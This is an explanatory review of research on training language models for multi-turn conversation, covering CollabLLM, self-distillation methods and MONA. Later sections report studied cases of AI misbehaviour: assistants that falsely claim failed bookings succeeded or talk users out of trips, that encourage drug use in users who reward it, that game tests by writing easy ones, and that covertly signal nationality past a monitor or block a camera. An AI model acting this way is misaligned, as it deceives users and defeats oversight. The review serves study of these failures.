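Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, gives each reply a *multiturn-aware reward*, which is the expected score of the whole conversation if it continues from that reply:

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, f | g)]

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, g is the user's goal and f is a possible continuation. R scores the complete conversation, and E is the average over continuations.

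Suppose reply A is a confident guess and reply B is a question. The developer simulates three continuations of each:

| Reply | Score now | Scores after three continuations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7 |

Training on single replies would favour A, while the multiturn-aware reward favours B. A leads to the best outcome when the guess is right, so if the developer simulated only one continuation of each reply, A would look better a third of the time.

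The score R has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

The task score compares the result with a reference solution. The length is the number of tokens in the conversation, and λ sets the penalty for it. A judge rates engagement from 0 to 1. To save computing time, the simulation follows each reply for only a few turns, with a language model as the user.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask questions. In the version of CollabLLM shown here, the model writes replies during training, and the training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

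| Task | Measure | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | Overlap with a real article's wording (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming | Programs that pass the tests, % | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Hard maths problems | Correct answers, % | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The paper's main result is an 18.5% average improvement over the model told to ask questions. This is a relative gain on low scores. In maths, the gain is four percentage points, or eight of 200 problems.

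Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but engagement was part of the training reward, so this mainly shows that the model learned what the researchers rewarded. A separate comparison on the document task is better evidence that looking ahead helps. Rewards that covered one to three future turns gave better results than rewards for the current reply alone, even when the current-reply rewards included the same task, length and engagement scores.

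CollabLLM also asked more clarifying questions on a task it had not trained on, but some were unnecessary. In a set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. It also asked for clarification on 27.7% of the clear questions, compared with 9.6% for the original. If failing to ask about an ambiguous question is as bad as asking about a clear one, CollabLLM does better than the original model only when at least a third of the questions are ambiguous.

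### A study with people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person had at least eight turns of conversation with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants using it finished 10.4% faster than with the original model and 15.6% faster than with the model told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones.

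Participants rated the documents they wrote with CollabLLM 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 56.9% gave a score of at least 9, compared with 39.3% for the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

These results are more convincing than the simulations because real people could get bored or annoyed. But the participants rated their own documents, and someone who enjoyed a conversation may think more highly of the document it produced. Ratings from independent readers could have separated the quality of the documents from the participants' enjoyment of the conversations.

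### Which turn deserves the credit

A reward for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply earned it. Working that out is called *credit assignment*. Suppose the assistant that planned a trip for the wrong date misread the date in the second of ten replies and made no other mistakes. Credit assignment would then mean tracing the failure to the second reply.

The simplest approach gives every reply in an interaction the same reward. GRPO, a common training method, runs several attempts at a task and compares each attempt's score with the average. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Every reply in a successful attempt then gets 0.75, and every reply in a failed one gets −0.25 (before a further scaling step). If a failed attempt contains nine good replies and one bad one, training makes all ten slightly less likely. These errors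 tend to cancel out over many conversations, because good replies also occur in successful attempts, but training takes longer.

Separate rewards for each turn give more precise feedback if the method for judging turns is accurate. Developers can also hold the conversation fixed up to a given turn, try different replies and compare what follows, as CollabLLM does. Any systematic difference in the results must then come from the reply. But trying two replies at each of ten turns, with three two-turn continuations per reply, adds 120 simulated turns to a ten-turn conversation.

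In 2024, Shani and colleagues and Gao and colleagues each extended learning from human preferences to conversations of several turns. Gao and colleagues called their method REFUEL. Wu and colleagues describe both methods as optimising rewards for trajectories, and criticise such methods for learning from completed conversations without modelling the effects of each reply.

A newer approach for agents uses hindsight. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), a copy of the model acts as a teacher for one turn at a time. The teacher receives the history up to that turn, the immediate result of the agent's action, the final outcome and a short diagnosis of what the agent did well or badly, but not the agent's later actions. Training then moves the agent's choice towards the teacher's.

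The diagnosis provides most of the benefit. Performance fell by only 1.0 point when the teacher didn't see the immediate result or the final outcome, but by 4.5 points when it saw only the immediate result. The method can also learn from a single failed run, which GRPO can't do because it needs several attempts to compare. A wrong diagnosis affects the training of only one turn, and by a limited amount.

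### A model that teaches itself

*Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. It gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward at the end gives one number for the whole conversation. The teacher is usually a stronger model. But a model that does poorly when a task is spread over several messages can often do the same task from a single message, so it can serve as its own teacher.

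Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) do this in *Found in Conversation* with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. In the snowball problem, the teacher would get all five pieces of information in one message, while the student would get them over five turns, along with its own earlier replies. The teacher writes an answer, and both copies assign probabilities to each token in it.

Suppose the teacher gives "five" a probability of 0.9 and "three" 0.1 at the point where the number of hours comes, while the student gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The training measures the difference with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

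D(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

For these probabilities, D is about 0.15. It would be 0 if they were identical and 0.69 if they did not overlap at all. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average D over the answer.

Before this stage, the model practises on example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details, then answers once it has everything. On its own, this practice raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths problems given over several messages from 44.7% to 55.6%, but it made models too reluctant to answer. Adding the teacher raised accuracy to 60.0% when the student's earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7% when the student wrote them itself. The difference between the last two results suggests that a model needs to practise with the kind of history it will produce, as Ross and Bagnell concluded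 from imitation learning.

The results for all five models were:

| Model | One message, before training | Several messages, before → after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 75% |

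As the smallest model improved in conversation, its accuracy when given the same pieces in a single message fell from 60.2% to 52.6%. It became about as accurate in conversation as it had been with a single message.

With a little extra training on answer formats, the models also improved at database queries and tool calls. Some of that gain is unrelated to conversation. Phi-4's accuracy on tool calls in conversation rose from 29.9% to 89.0%, far above the 67.3% it had originally scored with a single message, because it had learned to write calls in the required format.

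The test had only about 100 problems per task, and the simulated users were cooperative. In a small additional experiment where users stated wrong values and later corrected them, the trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as with ordinary users.

### Removing the model's own replies

*Found in Conversation* uses the teacher only for the final answer. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the intermediate replies. For those turns, the teacher gets everything the user has said so far but none of the model's earlier replies, so it shows how the model would respond without its own guesses in the history. For the final answer, the teacher also gets the complete request.

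Some middle replies differ so much from what the teacher would write that they provide poor feedback. MAIGO gives each one the weight

w = M / (M + δ)

where δ is the reply's distance from the teacher and M is the median distance in the conversation so far. A typical reply has a weight of ½, and one three times as far away has a weight of ¼.

Zheng and colleagues compared methods on maths, tool calls, database queries and code, with 100 training steps for each. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

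| Training | Complete request | Request in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 77.5 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, with a reward for the final result | 79.0 | 55.2 |
| RLSTA, which bases its rewards on the model's single-message performance | 79.4 | 57.6 |
| MAIGO | 78.6 | 66.1 |

The short training may favour MAIGO, since methods with one reward per conversation learn more slowly and might catch up with longer training. When Zheng and colleagues did not train the middle replies, the average fell from 66.1 to 61.6, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the other parts of the method. Tool calls improved the most, from 17.8% to 46.8%, but remained far below the 82.1% the trained model scored with complete requests.

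Their paper also contains some of the best evidence on why models get lost. The researchers took finished conversations with the untrained model, deleted all its earlier replies and had it answer again from the user's messages alone. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths and from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls. It also rose by about 5 points on both database queries and code, although the gain on code could be chance.

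Liu and colleagues' mediator clarified the request, but this experiment removed the model's own replies without clarifying it, and accuracy still rose. It remained lower than for complete requests on all four tasks, so the replies explain only part of the loss.

### Users who change their minds

A teacher with the complete request also has to know which request is current. Chen and colleagues, who created Intent-Eval, address this with Intent-OPSD. In the four-bag example, the teacher sees only the four-bag problem if the customer drops the idea of buying two, and only the two-bag problem if the customer accepts it. The student reads the whole conversation and writes an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

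The table shows average accuracy over four models and four kinds of task:

| Conversation | No training | Fine-tuning on examples | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Two neutral questions added | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| User accepts a change | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| User rejects a change | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

The method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest when users accepted a change. When they rejected one, it did no better than fine-tuning, and the maths accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 37.9% without training to 23.3%. Learning to follow the latest instruction may be easier than learning to ignore a suggestion that the user has dropped.

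All three self-teaching methods have so far been tried only on models with up to 26 billion parameters. OpenAI reports a related result for a much more capable agent, trained after the incidents in its internal use. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and OpenAI says that training for this ability produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". OpenAI gives no figures and also changed the model's training in other ways, so the size of the effect is unknown.

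### Learning to win approval

The methods above use a known correct answer or a complete request. Many conversations have neither, so a developer might use the user's approval as the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

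In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the assistant learned to provide it.

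The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond favourably to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving the others sensible advice. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little difference between the harmful models and the original.

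Adding safety datasets to the training data reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when they made up as much as 75% of it, although the models did better on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but became more likely to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

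The main limitation is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small number of real users need to reward it for the same problem to arise. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

These experiments don't show that longer conversations make manipulation worse. Most had only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm, though the training was unstable.

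A model can also learn to exploit a simulator or a scoring program without manipulating anyone. If simulated users answer every question, for example, a model may learn to ask more questions than real people will tolerate. The complaints about repeated questions in the CollabLLM study are consistent with this but don't establish it. Zheng and colleagues checked whether MAIGO had merely learned to suit the models that found and extracted its answers. They rescored a set of maths replies without those models, and MAIGO's advantage grew from 12.2 to 16.9 points.

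### Reward hacking over several steps

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies a form that takes several steps. At least two of these steps are necessary for the high reward but not enough on their own, so checking each step separately may reveal nothing wrong.

In their first experiment, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that has to pass them. It earns a reward for tests that are valid and correct, and another for passing them. Suppose it can choose between thorough tests and very easy ones:

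| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. In the experiment, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a program could pass them without solving the problem.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step only on that step's own reward, which can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

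ordinary training: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward at step i, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and aᵢ is the overseer's approval. In the example, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so MONA gives the model no reason to prefer the easy ones. If the overseer expects thorough tests to be more useful and adds 0.1 for them, the model learns to write those.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods. The MONA model earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

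In their second experiment, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but nationality always predicted the right decision in the artificial data.

With ordinary training, the model learned to covertly signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's more sceptically. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced its accuracy. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

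The researchers suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. They once accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal.

### The cost of foresight from an overseer

A model trained with MONA can learn only plans whose value the overseer can recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced that move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest trying better monitoring first.

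MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. A model could still flatter the user in one reply, or hard-code the expected test outputs into a program. Training still rewards the model for impressing the overseer at each step.

A third experiment shows the trade-off between safety and performance. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, while a camera watches the hole and ends the task when a box goes in. The agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. As the training took more future steps into account, the agent became more likely to block the camera. But when the overseer's estimates were poor, an agent whose training considered very few future steps often failed to do the task.

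*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the main result and replaces the ideal overseer with models that learned to give approval. In short trial runs in a single environment, the researchers observed no reward hacking, but the agents became much worse at the task. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole also has little opportunity to cheat.

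### Do longer horizons help or harm?

CollabLLM and MONA disagree about whether training should reward a reply for its later effects. Wu and colleagues want to do so because a good question is useful only for the answer it brings. But a manipulative question can also raise the final score, and Farquhar and colleagues would remove such rewards because they also encourage steps that corrupt a later evaluation.

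The methods also conflict on a technical point. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. Reward hacking returned because the model in training learned to use its first step to influence the fixed copy. CollabLLM's reward also comes from simulated continuations, with a simulated user in place of the fixed copy, so it may create a similar incentive, though neither paper tests this.

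Safety is also a good reason to look further ahead. The assistant in the booking task lied because the user rated it before discovering that there was no reservation. A rating given after the traveller reached the airport would have penalised the lie. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose reducing sycophancy by showing the people who give feedback a simulation of what would happen next. Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on outcomes can reward strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, as in the loan task.

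The source of the reward seems to matter at least as much as how many turns it covers. Williams and colleagues found serious manipulation with one or two turns, because the reward was approval that a model could win dishonestly. By contrast, a model can't change the correct answer to a maths problem by charming the user. CollabLLM combines both kinds of reward, using reference solutions and a judge's rating of engagement. The reference solutions are a reasonable basis for longer horizons, but the engagement score needs more caution, especially if developers replace the judge with real users' ratings.

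Self-distillation avoids much of this conflict. In the teaching stage of *Found in Conversation*, the model learns to match the answer it gives when it sees the complete request. Its earlier replies receive no reward, so it has no incentive to change what the user wants. But this works only if the developer can write down the complete request in advance, which is rarely possible when the user is still working out what to say, as in a personal statement.

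### Training for complementarity

None of this work measures complementarity. The three self-teaching papers report task scores with simulated users. Wu and colleagues recruited people, but they compared three assistants with one another, not with a person or an assistant writing alone. Their results therefore show only that people preferred CollabLLM to the other assistants.

A developer could try to train for complementarity by setting the reward to the team's score minus the better of the two solo scores. However, training could then increase the reward by making the AI worse on its own. Suppose a person scores 60 alone, the AI 75 and the team 80, for a reward of 5. If training lowered the AI's solo score to 65, the reward would rise to 15 although the team had not improved.

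Using the original model's solo score as a fixed baseline would prevent this. Subtracting a fixed number doesn't change which replies earn the most, so the developer could just reward the team's score and would need the solo scores only for the final test.

Simulating the person during training is the harder problem. In most of these experiments, the simulated user supplies facts or preferences, and the model does the rest of the task. A model trained this way can learn to ask for missing information, but it can't learn when to trust a nurse's judgement over its own, because a language model playing a nurse doesn't have a nurse's experience. Noorani and colleagues' method does learn from real people's answers, but it adjusts which options an AI lists rather than retraining the model.

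Testing for complementarity would be much easier than training for it. The CollabLLM study paid $10 per conversation and had about 67 people per assistant, so adding a group of the same size who wrote alone would have cost about $670. Participants answered short questions about their topic before they began, and the assistant could have written a document from those answers by itself. Independent readers could have rated all the documents without knowing who or what had written them.
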